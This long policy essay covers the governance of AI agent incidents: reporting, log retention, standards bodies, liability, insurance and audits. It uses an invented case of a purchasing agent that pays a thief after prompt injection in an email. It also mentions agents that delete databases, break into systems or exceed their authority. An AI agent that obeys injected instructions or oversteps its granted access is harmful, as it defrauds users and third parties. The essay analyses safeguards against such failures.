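The last group comes mainly from a proposal in Eurasia Review for a common record of control incidents and near misses. It also calls for separating what the agent did from researchers' guesses about what it intended. This matters because "the agent tried to hide the payment" and "the agent's summary did not mention the payment" could describe the same log.

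Some evidence is too sensitive to include in every report. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep complete logs, the model's written reasoning and a history of changes, and give them to investigators on request. But companies may not store these records long enough. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept none for some customers under agreements with them. Thirty days would be long enough to investigate the false invoice, which the supplier noticed quickly, but not an incident that surfaced after 84 days. Ezell and colleagues suggest longer storage where mistakes are more likely or more serious, for example when an agent can make purchases.

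Ezell and colleagues use the 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot to show what outsiders miss without these records. Public advisories don't reveal whether the model failed to recognise the email's hidden instructions as hostile or recognised them and obeyed anyway. An investigator would need the logs and the model's reasoning to tell which happened. The framework is only a proposal, and they did not test whether investigators who use it find more causes.

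### Sharing among developers and governments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most capable models, has a founding mandate to set up secure channels for sharing information. According to NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a presentation at the agency's May workshop, these channels carry information about flaws in models, threats from people trying to gain access to models or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum takes no part in mandatory reporting.

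These categories suit a developer that discovers a new way to bypass a model's safeguards and wants to warn its competitors. None of them obviously covers an agent that breaks into a stranger's system without an attacker's help, although a developer could report the underlying weakness as a flaw. The furniture maker would hear about such a flaw only if its developer passed on the warning. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan proposed a broader centre for sharing information about AI threats, similar to the ISACs. The plan aimed it at critical infrastructure, so a small manufacturer might not hear from it either.

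Sharing between countries is at an early stage. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. Fewer than 30% of them (at most seven) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment could have missed confidential schemes.

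The United States announced an AI incident channel with China on 25 September 2026, Axios reported. The channel might prevent one government from mistaking a runaway agent for a deliberate attack by the other. But each government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel would depend on companies reporting incidents to their own governments.

### What can public databases add?

Public incident databases can combine cases from many companies, which a developer studying only its own logs can't do. However, these databases lack companies' private logs. As Ezell and colleagues point out, a government could in principle collect both the cases and the logs, but compulsory reporting is only beginning.

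Databases also differ in what they collect. The AI Incident Database includes alleged "near harm", while the OECD's definition of an incident requires actual harm. If the bank had blocked the thief's payment, the event could have qualified for the AI Incident Database but would not have met the OECD's definition. The OECD calls an event that could plausibly lead to an incident a "hazard". The AI Incident Database also offers several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues note that none covers all its entries. This makes it difficult to track one kind of failure over time in the database.

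Public reports are still valuable because automated monitors miss some incidents. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those were general cloud service failures, so the share for agents could be quite different. But the false invoice also came to light when the supplier telephoned.

### Why does aviation protect people who report near misses?

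In December 1974, an airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), set up a national reporting programme the following year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA began collecting the reports instead. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. Accidents, crimes and deliberate violations get no such protection.

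The regulator gives up little in return for this information, because often only the crew knows about a near miss. Without their report, the regulator could neither impose a penalty nor learn from the event. Aviation investigators also look beyond the pilot's mistake. The classification Ezell and colleagues describe includes working conditions, supervision and the organisation's decisions.

According to Sidhu and colleagues, AI has no widely adopted equivalent. A clerk who sees the purchasing agent attempt a forbidden order is in a similar position to the pilot. If she gave the agent too much access, she has a reason to say nothing, especially since the order failed and nobody else noticed. Her company could promise not to punish her for an honest mistake, and an independent body could collect reports like hers from many companies.

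The case for protecting a large developer is weaker. Agents leave logs, so the developer may already have evidence of a near miss even if nobody admits to it. The developer also has far more influence than a pilot over whether the same failure happens again, and immunity could reduce its incentive to prevent it. Protecting only prompt reports of near misses that hurt no one would avoid much of this problem.

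### Legal exposure and misuse

A detailed report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. Ezell and colleagues argue that uncertainty about liability discourages companies from documenting and sharing incidents. California and New York have tried to reduce this fear by exempting incident reports from their public records laws. Each state will instead publish an annual summary with anonymous, combined figures, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. Because there are so few frontier developers, an informative summary may reveal which company had an incident.

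Confidentiality protects developers less than aviation's reporting system protects the people who use it. New York's office must consider passing reports to the attorney general, who can sue a large developer for breaking its own published safety framework. A developer might therefore have to submit a report that helps prove its own violation. It still has a strong reason to comply, because failing to report is also a violation.

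The slides from NIST's workshop warn that peer sharing could accidentally trigger a duty to report, which might lead companies to share less. They also warn against deadlines that leave too little time for analysis. The concern about deadlines is easier to address, since the EU Act accepts an incomplete first report and both US states let developers amend theirs. The concern about peer sharing is harder to address because New York's deadline depends on what a developer knows, so a warning to competitors could become evidence that the developer already knew enough to report. Exempting such warnings might encourage sharing, but it could also let a company tell its competitors about a serious incident weeks before it tells the authorities.

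Publishing everything could also help attackers, as it can with software flaws. Eurasia Review's article suggests giving technical details confidentially to regulators and affected operators, and publishing a summary of the scope, consequences, limits of the investigation and steps to prevent a repeat. This division is sensible, but somebody has to check the summary against the full report, and Ezell and colleagues caution that regulators may lack the expertise to analyse these incidents.

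Neither concern justifies keeping the details from the people harmed. The furniture maker can leave the supplier's name and the exact wording of the thief's email out of a public account. But the supplier needs to know which of its messages the thief received, even if that information helps it claim compensation.

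## Who sets the standards that agents share?

An investigator could follow an agent across several companies more easily if the companies all kept logs in the same format. A supplier could block one agent without blocking others if every credential named the agent using it. Such measures depend on common standards, so the people who write the standards influence how well others can respond to a failure. The people who write the most widely used agent protocol work for a handful of technology companies.

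### Formal bodies, consortia and single companies

Bucknall and colleagues distinguish between the kinds of organisation that write technical standards:

- **Formal standards bodies** have official recognition. They include the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency.
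- **Industry consortia** have no government recognition or authority. Both the IETF and the Agentic AI Foundation belong in this group, although they make decisions very differently.
- **A single company** can publish a specification and persuade others to use it, as Anthropic did with MCP in 2024.

MCP passed from a single company to a consortium in December 2025. By then it was already a de facto standard, meaning it had become common through use without being adopted by a formal body. Nobody has to use MCP, but a supplier that wants customers' agents to place orders has a strong reason to support it.

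### TCP/IP against OSI

In the 1980s, an informal standard and a formal one competed to connect the world's computers. The informal one was TCP/IP, the pair of protocols that still carries internet traffic. IP labels each packet of data with an address and routes it, and TCP makes sure the data arrives complete and in order. The US military research agency DARPA paid for its development. The agency's network, ARPANET, switched off the previous protocol on 1 January 1983, leaving TCP/IP as the only option.

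The formal standard was Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which came from ISO and a telephone committee that is now part of the ITU. The European Community and national telephone administrations endorsed it, as did IBM and other large computer makers.

OSI's committees tried to write complete specifications before anyone had built working versions. National delegations had competing interests, and the compromises between them made the specifications so complicated that different companies' products had trouble working together. The IETF, by contrast, expected proposals to come with working software, and changed specifications as people used them. By the early 1990s, many of the committees writing OSI were coordinating their work by email over TCP/IP. The growth of the web after 1993 made TCP/IP almost impossible to displace, and governments stopped insisting on OSI.

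The contest is good evidence that official backing can't make a standard succeed if it is hard to implement. It is weaker evidence that informal standards usually win, because TCP/IP had a head start, loyal users in universities, and a powerful government sponsor that could turn off the alternative on its own network.

TCP/IP's win over OSI also doesn't show that it was the safer design. In 1989, Steve Bellovin described serious security flaws in TCP/IP, including the lack of any way to check that a packet came from its stated sender. The digital certificates behind HTTPS follow X.509, a standard from the OSI work, so a formal body can contribute a useful component even when its overall plan fails.

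Bucknall and colleagues advise governments to accept that an industry protocol may become the standard before a formal process finishes. That seems right for agents, though it makes the internal rules of the industry groups that write these protocols more important.

### How the Internet Engineering Task Force decides

The IETF has no members and reserves no seats for governments. Anyone can join the working groups that write its protocols. The furniture maker's clerk could comment on a draft if she had the time and understood it.

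Working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by counting votes. The chair judges whether the group broadly agrees and has dealt with the objections, sometimes by asking people in the room to hum. A board of senior engineers called the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG) then gives final approval.

A ten-person nominating committee appoints those senior engineers, who form the IESG, and the members of other leadership bodies, mostly for two years. Each year, the IETF draws the committee at random from a pool of eligible volunteers. Someone can qualify by attending three of the last five meetings, for example. A company could try to fill the pool with its employees, but if they made up a tenth of the volunteers, it could expect only about one of the ten places.

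The community can also remove a leader early. If 20 eligible participants sign a petition, the IETF randomly draws a separate recall committee, which can dismiss the leader by a three-quarters majority.

These rules have not made everyone equally influential. People take part as individuals, but technology companies pay some of them to do it full-time, and employees of a few companies created many key protocols. Critics call this corporate capture. One analysis cited by Bucknall and colleagues found that the most influential 10% of contributors wrote 32–42% of drafts between 2010 and 2019. Other people wrote most drafts, but authorship is weak evidence of whose arguments prevail. Other critics say a confrontational working style drives away nonprofit organisations.

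### Who controls MCP?

The Linux Foundation (2025) launched the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025 and described it as "neutral" and "open". The charter allows at most eight members in the top tier, "platinum", and the same eight companies have held those places since the launch: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation still listed platinum membership, which costs $350,000, as "Not Available".

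Each platinum member appoints one person to the governing board, which controls the budget and reviews new projects. Gold members pay $200,000 and together elect one more board member. Silver members get no seat, and neither do the nonprofits, universities and government bodies that can join for free. Only platinum members' representatives sit on the technical committee. A company with 60 employees could join for $10,000 and take part in working groups, but could not vote for anyone on the board.

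For the first three years, a platinum member that has donated a project can also veto changes to the charter, new policies, new projects and any increase in platinum seats. Bucknall and colleagues identify Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as having this veto.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project, rather than the foundation, writes the protocol. It has two lead maintainers and, below them, six other core maintainers. According to the project's rules as of December 2026, the leads can veto any decision and appoint or remove core maintainers. They hold the position for life, and if one leaves, the other chooses the successor.

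| | IETF | Agentic AI Foundation | MCP project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part | Anyone | Paying organisations, and approved nonprofits, universities and government bodies | Anyone can propose a change |
| Who has the final say | The IESG, after rough consensus in a working group | A board with eight platinum seats and one gold seat | Two lead maintainers |
| How leaders get their positions | A randomly drawn committee appoints them | Platinum members appoint eight, and gold members elect one | The leads choose core maintainers and their own successors |
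| How the community can remove them | Petition and recall committee | No procedure | No procedure |

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's contributor rules, someone can lose a role for misconduct or long inactivity, but contributors cannot dismiss a lead for making decisions they dislike.

Bucknall and colleagues argue that only the two leads can decide to make the project more accountable. This is true in that only the leads may propose a change to its governance, but two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve it, so the leads need at least four of the other six. This is a weak check, since the leads can replace those six.

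The project reserves no seats for companies and treats its maintainers as individuals, much as the IETF does. But in October 2026, all of its lead and core maintainers worked for the eight platinum companies, and one lead maintainer also chaired the foundation's technical committee. Company employees are influential in both the project and the IETF, but a group of ordinary participants can replace them in the IETF.

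### The case for concentrated control

A small group can act quickly and keep a design coherent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project says it limits the number of core maintainers for this reason, and an earlier MCP governance proposal warned that a project without clear authority could fragment. A small group might also be able to impose a security measure that a larger one would argue about for years. Bucknall and colleagues accept that concentrated power may help security, or even be necessary for it.

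In *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, Nalley (2026) credits the foundation's neutral governance for a joint project between two fierce competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic. They developed an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a conversation, and released it on 26 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the foundation's launch. ChatGPT, Claude and two other products adopted it. Nalley chairs the foundation's board and works for AWS, so he is not a neutral judge. The two companies were also building on existing work, and they might have cooperated without a foundation.

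Nalley also says anyone can watch the technical committee's meetings. This helps outsiders learn why the committee made a decision, but doesn't let them change it.

Other projects have grown quickly with less concentrated control. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, another part of the Linux Foundation, gives silver members up to three board seats and has a separate board for organisations that use its software but don't sell it. Contributors to Kubernetes, the foundation's best-known project, elect its steering committee to two-year terms. PyTorch, a widely used AI toolkit, has a lead maintainer much like MCP's, but a large majority of its core maintainers can remove that person. None of these projects has a cap on its top tier or a three-year veto for donors.

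MCP is open source, so people who dislike how its leaders run it may copy the specification and develop their own version. Bucknall and colleagues doubt this would work in practice. A rival protocol would need large companies behind it, and many of the obvious candidates already support MCP through the foundation.

### Does it matter who decides?

The objection to this arrangement is about legitimacy, meaning whether the people who live under a decision have good reason to accept it. Bucknall and colleagues borrow three tests from political science. *Input* legitimacy depends on whether the people affected have a say, *output* legitimacy on whether the results serve them, and *throughput* legitimacy on whether the process is open and its leaders answerable. MCP's largely public development helps its throughput legitimacy, but contributors have little power over its leaders. Its stewards call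 MCP "critical infrastructure for AI", so people who never contribute code also have a stake in how it works.

Bucknall and colleagues do not claim that anyone has abused this power, and they don't assess MCP's output legitimacy, which is probably what the furniture maker cares about most. It would rather have a secure protocol from eight companies than an insecure one that everybody helped write. But it has no direct way to press for security if those companies have other priorities. A lead maintainer could favour their employer's products, or reject a security measure the employer found inconvenient.

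The IETF isn't especially democratic either. A few thousand engineers, not representative of the public, write rules for billions of people. The IETF's advantage over MCP is that its leaders can lose their positions.

The April 2026 dispute over how MCP starts servers on a user's own computer shows why it matters who sets the standard. Anthropic told OX Security that the safeguards were up to application developers, and the MCP project then updated its security policy to say so. The policy doesn't bind courts, but researchers who report a similar weakness can now expect to be told that it isn't a flaw in MCP.

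The IETF might have reached the same conclusion, but the working group's chair would have had to make sure that the group addressed the objection before adopting the text. In MCP, the people who maintained the software also decided whether its behaviour counted as a flaw. Tellingly, the reply came from Anthropic, four months after the company had given MCP away.

The specification also puts responsibility on users, who "must explicitly consent to and understand all data access and operations". The furniture maker's clerk can approve a payment, but she can't be expected to understand everything a supplier's server does with her data.

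### Who is writing what?

Many organisations have begun work on agents, but their documents have very different standing. The statuses below are the latest available.

| Organisation | Work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic AI Foundation | MCP and Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol for messages between agents | Published and in use; a version of MCP is dated 28 July 2026 |
| IETF | Web Bot Auth, on how automated programs identify themselves to websites | Working group formed October 2025 |
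| IETF | "agentproto", on longer interactions involving several agents | Proposed group, July 2026 |
| IETF | "DAWN", on how agents find one another | Proposed group, July 2026 |
| World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) | A protocol for agents | Community group, active in November 2025 |
| NIST | Identity and security of agents | Concept paper and request for comments, early 2026 |
| ITU | Standards specifically for agents | In development, October 2026 |
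| ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC | AI in general | Published standards, but none specifically about agents, October 2026 |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology | Standards specifically for agents | In development, October 2026 |

The European bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing standards to support the EU AI Act. These mainly cover how providers of high-risk systems manage risk, rather than how agents communicate.

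NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. The initiative aims to promote trusted use of agents and to "cement" US dominance in the technology, and these aims could conflict if a good standard came from outside the US. NIST's concept paper on agent identity and its request for comments on agent security are consultations, so companies cannot yet comply with them as standards. NIST is also working with the industry groups that develop protocols, which Bucknall and colleagues take as a sign that NIST accepts their importance.

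Community groups at the W3C, which develops web standards, can write specifications, but these are not official W3C standards. W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org from November 2025 by thread* (2025) shows one such group holding regular meetings about agents.

Internet-Drafts, the documents in which people propose ideas to the IETF, can cause similar confusion. Anybody can post one, so a vendor may advertise an "IETF draft" that no working group has adopted. According to a notice on an agent protocol draft (IETF, 2026), these documents last at most six months and readers should cite them only as "work in progress".

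AI tools have made such drafts much easier to produce. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, a talk at the IETF's July 2026 meeting, Nottingham warned that AI-generated drafts and long AI-assisted messages were flooding the groups. The same tools can help people who don't speak English take part, but an organisation that lets anyone contribute has to find people to read everything submitted.

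### The IETF's July meeting

The IETF announced its Web Bot Auth group in the IESG's *WG Action* (2025), but has found it harder to agree on a broader role. In March 2026 it held a session just to list existing efforts, including those of the W3C and the Linux Foundation, according to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)*.

About 200 of them answered polls on whether to form the agentproto group. The IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026) are a draft that a chair compiled with an AI tool, but they give a useful picture of rough consensus at work:

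| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the IETF the right place for this work? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
| Should it form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

The polls were not binding, and the chairs sent the scope back to a mailing list for revision. A simple majority vote would have created a group whose scope most people rejected. This process is slower than a vote, but it stops the majority from ignoring a problem it has identified.

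The last two rows are more worrying because many more people offered to work on documents than to build anything from them, which resembles OSI more than TCP/IP. The real interest in building may be greater, since the chairs added the question about implementation during the session and some engineers can't make commitments for their employers.

Some participants asked why MCP and A2A users would switch to a new IETF layer when both protocols already handled long interactions. One pointed out that the next version of MCP would remove its built-in sessions, while the proposed group wanted to standardise sessions. Stephen Farrell, an IETF participant, suggested letting others show that a design could work safely before deciding which gaps to fill. Supporters answered that companies were building incompatible systems with poor security, and that the IETF was better at scrutinising security and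 privacy.

The proposal's presenters came from Nokia, China Mobile, Huawei, Cisco and Alibaba, none of which has a platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation. These companies may be involved simply because they know more about networks. But companies with little control over MCP also have a commercial reason to move some of the work to an organisation where they have more influence.

A participant reported that someone from MCP had proposed changes to the group's charter. The chairs said the group could coordinate with MCP and A2A but not direct them, so even a finished IETF standard would depend on the companies behind those protocols choosing to adopt it.

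## What would make companies adopt safeguards and pay for shared defences?

Companies have less reason to adopt a standard or safeguard when much of the benefit goes to others, as happened with HTTPS. A deployer gets cheaper work from an agent immediately, while other people may bear much of the loss when the agent fails.

In an invented example, the furniture maker can pay $3,000 a year for a safeguard that holds payments to new accounts and limits what the agent can do with the mailbox. The safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a serious incident from 5% to 1%. An incident would cost $100,000, of which $30,000 would fall on the furniture maker and $70,000 on its supplier and the people whose details are in the mailbox.

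The safeguard costs $3,000 a year and prevents an average loss of $4,000 a year (4% of $100,000), so it is worth having overall. But the furniture maker would save only $1,200 of that, so buying the safeguard would leave it $1,800 a year worse off. For the firm to adopt it, someone has to make it cheaper, make the firm bear more of the loss, or require it.

### Safe defaults and purchasing conditions

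If the harness came with the payment hold switched on, the delays might cost the furniture maker only a few hundred dollars a year. That is less than $1,200, so the firm would have no reason to turn it off. Chrome's warnings about insecure pages and Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions are also on by default. But Railway did not extend the delay to deletions by software until after PocketOS had lost its database. A vendor may also worry about losing sales if a default interrupts customers. For agents, the only evidence so far is individual cases like Railway's, and nobody has measured how much harm these defaults prevent.

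A large customer can also refuse to buy products that lack a safeguard, as the US government did when it required HTTPS on its own websites. For agents, such purchasing requirements were mostly still under discussion in 2026. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's May workshop wanted contracts to include audit rights, so customers could check a vendor's controls before anything went wrong.

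The furniture maker is too small to negotiate such terms. It would benefit mainly if a government or a bank demanded them and the vendor then offered them to everyone.

### Who is liable for the false invoice?

Liability makes a company pay for harm it causes to others. If the furniture maker had to cover the whole $100,000, the safeguard would save it $4,000 a year. For the safeguard to be worth buying, the firm would have to expect to bear at least $75,000 of the loss, which means the other parties would have to recover about 64% of their losses from it. Victims who can't tell whose agent harmed them will recover much less, so liability depends on good logs and identification.

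After the agent pays the thief, the supplier will first seek payment from the furniture maker, because paying the wrong person doesn't normally settle a debt. Some US courts, however, have put such losses on whichever party could more easily have prevented the fraud. The furniture maker is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot's wrong advice and rejected the argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that develop, modify or use an AI system from arguing in their defence that it caused the harm autonomously.

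The furniture maker could try to recover its loss from the developer by arguing that the model should have detected the false email. The developer would probably reply that prompt injection is a well-known weakness and that the furniture maker chose to let the agent make payments. The developer's contract may also cap what it owes. A claim against the harness vendor would be stronger if the vendor had promised an approval step that didn't work.

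The tool provider did nothing wrong here, because the supplier's server only took orders and issued invoices. In the Postmark case, the server's author would clearly be at fault, but victims may be unable to find the author or collect any money.

People outside these contracts have less protection. In many common-law countries, negligence law rarely compensates strangers for purely financial losses. The EU's revised product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets individuals claim for injury, damage to private property and destruction of private data without proving negligence, but it wouldn't cover the supplier's lost income. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

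### Could voluntary guidance become the measure of reasonable care?

A US court deciding a negligence claim asks whether the defendant took reasonable care. In 1947, the judge Learned Hand proposed comparing the cost of a precaution with the average loss it would prevent. By that test, the furniture maker would be negligent if it skipped the safeguard, because the safeguard costs $3,000 and would prevent an average loss of $4,000. The test includes losses to other people, which the firm left out of its calculation.

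Real companies rarely know these numbers, so courts also look at common practice and official advice. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review expect the voluntary guidance of October 2026 to become the benchmark for judging whether a company designed and deployed AI reasonably, despite its disclaimer that it is not legal guidance. That is plausible for developers, its main audience. Someone suing the furniture maker would more likely cite the joint guidance of May 2026, which advises using agents only for low-risk tasks and therefore counts against letting one pay invoices.

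Neither document binds a court, and a company can be negligent even if it does what its competitors do. In 1932, Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for losing barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few tug owners supplied radios at the time.

The threat of lawsuits can also make companies more secretive. The same lawyers suggest running some incident investigations under a lawyer's direction, so the company can keep the findings out of court. Other companies might then never learn from those findings.

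### Insurance

An insurer can reward safeguards with a lower premium. If the furniture maker were liable for the full loss, the safeguard would cut its average claims by $4,000 a year, so an insurer could afford a discount larger than the safeguard's $3,000 cost. But the insurer has to know that the safeguard exists. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, published by the US think tank CSIS, argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the controls they claim to have are real. An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones has to charge them similar premiums, and may decide not to cover AI at all, which CSIS calls "regulating by withdrawal".

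Insurers treat AI differently in different kinds of policy:

| Type of policy | Treatment of AI |
|---|---|
| General liability | Optional exclusions for generative AI, released in January 2026 |
| Claims over management decisions and professional mistakes | At least one insurer has a very broad AI exclusion |
| Cyber | Mostly clarifications of how existing cover applies |
| Separate AI policies | A few products, including one for agents due in January 2027 |

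The general liability exclusions come from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" arising out of generative AI, according to the office's parent company, whose description appears in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* gives a definition of generative AI that includes any trained system able to create text or code, so it would probably include the purchasing agent. The exclusion would matter little for the false invoice, which injured nobody, but it could matter a great deal if the agent ordered weaker hinges and a cupboard door fell on a customer.

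Joe Lam, who helped write the exclusions, told Insurance Journal that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. He argues that without exclusions, insurers might refuse to cover some companies altogether. An exclusion leaves the company with a reason to be careful, since it must pay for its own mistakes. But if a loss bankrupts the company, the people harmed may get nothing.

Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* found that most cyber insurers were clarifying their wording rather than excluding AI. Cyber policies usually require a security event, such as a break-in, and an agent that misuses access it was given may not count as one. Infosecurity Magazine's opinion article *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* argues that PocketOS's deletion might not have been covered for this reason. The furniture maker would have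 a better claim for the false invoice, which involved a thief, than for a mistaken order of 4,000 hinges. Even if a claim involving AI is covered, a policy with a $5 million limit may pay only $500,000, according to the article.

Cowbell, which insures smaller US businesses, offers the clearest sign that insurers are linking cover to controls on agents. It says it will assess how well a customer can observe its agents, how much autonomy they have and how the customer governs them. According to the National Law Review's *Affirmative AI Insurance Continues to Grow as AI Agents Create New Risks*, Cowbell's policy covers cases where agents exceed their authority or act without required approval, and may cover misdirected payments. The policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027, so there are no claims yet to show whether these assessments reduce losses. An interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks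 are challenging the insurance landscape* could not confirm that AI governance was a standard criterion for cover across the industry.

Insurance works least well for a fault in a widely used model, which could affect thousands of customers at once. Infosecurity Magazine reports an Aon executive's view that insurers could absorb one $400 million loss but not 10,000 claims from an error by a single AI provider. Reuters reports that some insurers are discussing policy exclusions for such events.

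### Independent audits in Illinois and the White House accord

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). On 29 September, Donald Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also calls for outside auditors. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026).

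The Illinois column below follows the General Assembly's engrossed bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which is an earlier text than the act Pritzker signed.

| | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI |
| What the auditor checks | Compliance with the Act's safety framework rules, and internal controls | Whether controls, monitoring and detection work as intended |
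| Auditor's independence | No financial interest in each other; payment can't depend on the result | "Independent", with no detailed rules |
| Who sees the report | The public and state officials, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |
| Start | Yearly from 2028 | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | None |

The accord starts sooner and deals more directly with agents, since its signatories promise that their models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. But outsiders may never learn what a company's auditor found. The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors by the end of December but have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards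 for internal controls in place, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets no single testing method. The companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, their own industry body, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*, so they may help write the standards for their own audits. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) sees a "giant loophole" in the accord on the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her company sells AI audits, so it would gain from stricter rules on who may carry them out.

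The Illinois Act gives the public more, but its auditors mainly check whether a developer follows the framework it wrote. Someone harmed by an agent cannot sue under the Act. A first fine is at most 0.2% of annual revenue, even for the smallest developer covered, so bad publicity may be the bigger threat.

In both schemes, the developer chooses and pays its auditor. A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, suggests that this can make audits less reliable. Factories there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. The researchers assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report a false pass, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. Neither Illinois nor the accord assigns auditors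 this way. AI controls are also harder to recheck than a chimney's emissions, because there is no single reading to compare.

### CVE, Heartbleed and Project Glasswing

Liability and audits give a company reasons to protect its own operations, but they do little to fund a defence that everybody uses. The CVE list of software flaws is one such defence. On 15 April 2025, MITRE warned that its US government contract to run the list would expire the next day. CISA extended the contract at the last minute, for eleven months. Some members of CVE's board announced a foundation to reduce the list's dependence on one government, and the EU opened its own database of flaws in May. More funders would make the list less likely to shut down, but competing catalogues could give the same flaw different names, which is the confusion CVE was meant to end.

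Heartbleed, disclosed in April 2014, was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypted much of the web's traffic. A computer could test its connection by sending OpenSSL a short message and asking for it back. The sender also stated the message's length, which OpenSSL didn't check. An attacker could send one word, claim that it was 64,000 characters long, and receive whatever came next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or encryption keys.

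Some of the world's richest companies relied on OpenSSL, yet it received about $2,000 a year in donations and had one full-time developer. Within weeks of the Heartbleed disclosure, a group of large technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to support important open-source projects. The money paid for more OpenSSL developers, but it went to projects that people already knew were important. In December 2021, a severe flaw became public in Log4j, another widely used program that volunteers maintained. Many open-source MCP servers could end up in the same position, with thousands of companies depending on a maintainer none of them pays.

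Anthropic's Project Glasswing aims to find such flaws early. FAI describes Anthropic bringing together major technology companies to use its Mythos model to strengthen their critical software. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic allowed only trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, to use Mythos, and had just added 150 organisations. Restricting access gives defenders a useful head start and keeps the model away from some attackers. However, Anthropic decides who gets access, and a volunteer who maintains an MCP server is less likely to get it than a bank. Finding flaws also creates work for the people who have to fix them.

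Governments can pay for defences that no company has a good reason to fund alone. The White House's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, makes it US policy to work with companies to strengthen government and private systems. Private money is available too, though the donor chooses what to support. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, plans to give $130 million in resilience grants.

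### What would a response team for agents need?

CERT/CC started with four part-time staff, but a team for agents would need more, because agents can do serious damage overnight. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time jobs even before allowing for holidays and illness. The team would need people who can read an agent's logs, trace its credentials and test a model, as well as people who already know whom to call at banks and hosting companies.

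It would also need information that other companies hold. In the July attack, a team with a contact on duty at each large developer could have asked all of them to search their logs for Hugging Face's addresses. A narrow search like the one Chocron and colleagues propose would usually be enough to find the account responsible.

CERT/CC relied on cooperation, and a new team could begin the same way. But a developer facing lawsuits may refuse to help, or may delete its logs on schedule. The most useful legal power would probably be the power to order a company to preserve records temporarily, which places little burden on the company if the suspicion is wrong. A power to shut agents down is riskier, because a mistaken order could stop a hospital's scheduling. It would be safer to require each developer to have someone on call who can stop its agents, and to leave compulsory shutdowns to courts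 or regulators.

Once the emergency is over, a separate body could investigate what caused it. In September 2026, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill for a five-member board to investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. ExecutiveGov describes the proposed board as non-regulatory, which might make companies more willing to talk to it. An earlier US board that reviewed major cyber incidents could not compel companies to give evidence, and the government dismissed its members in January 2025.

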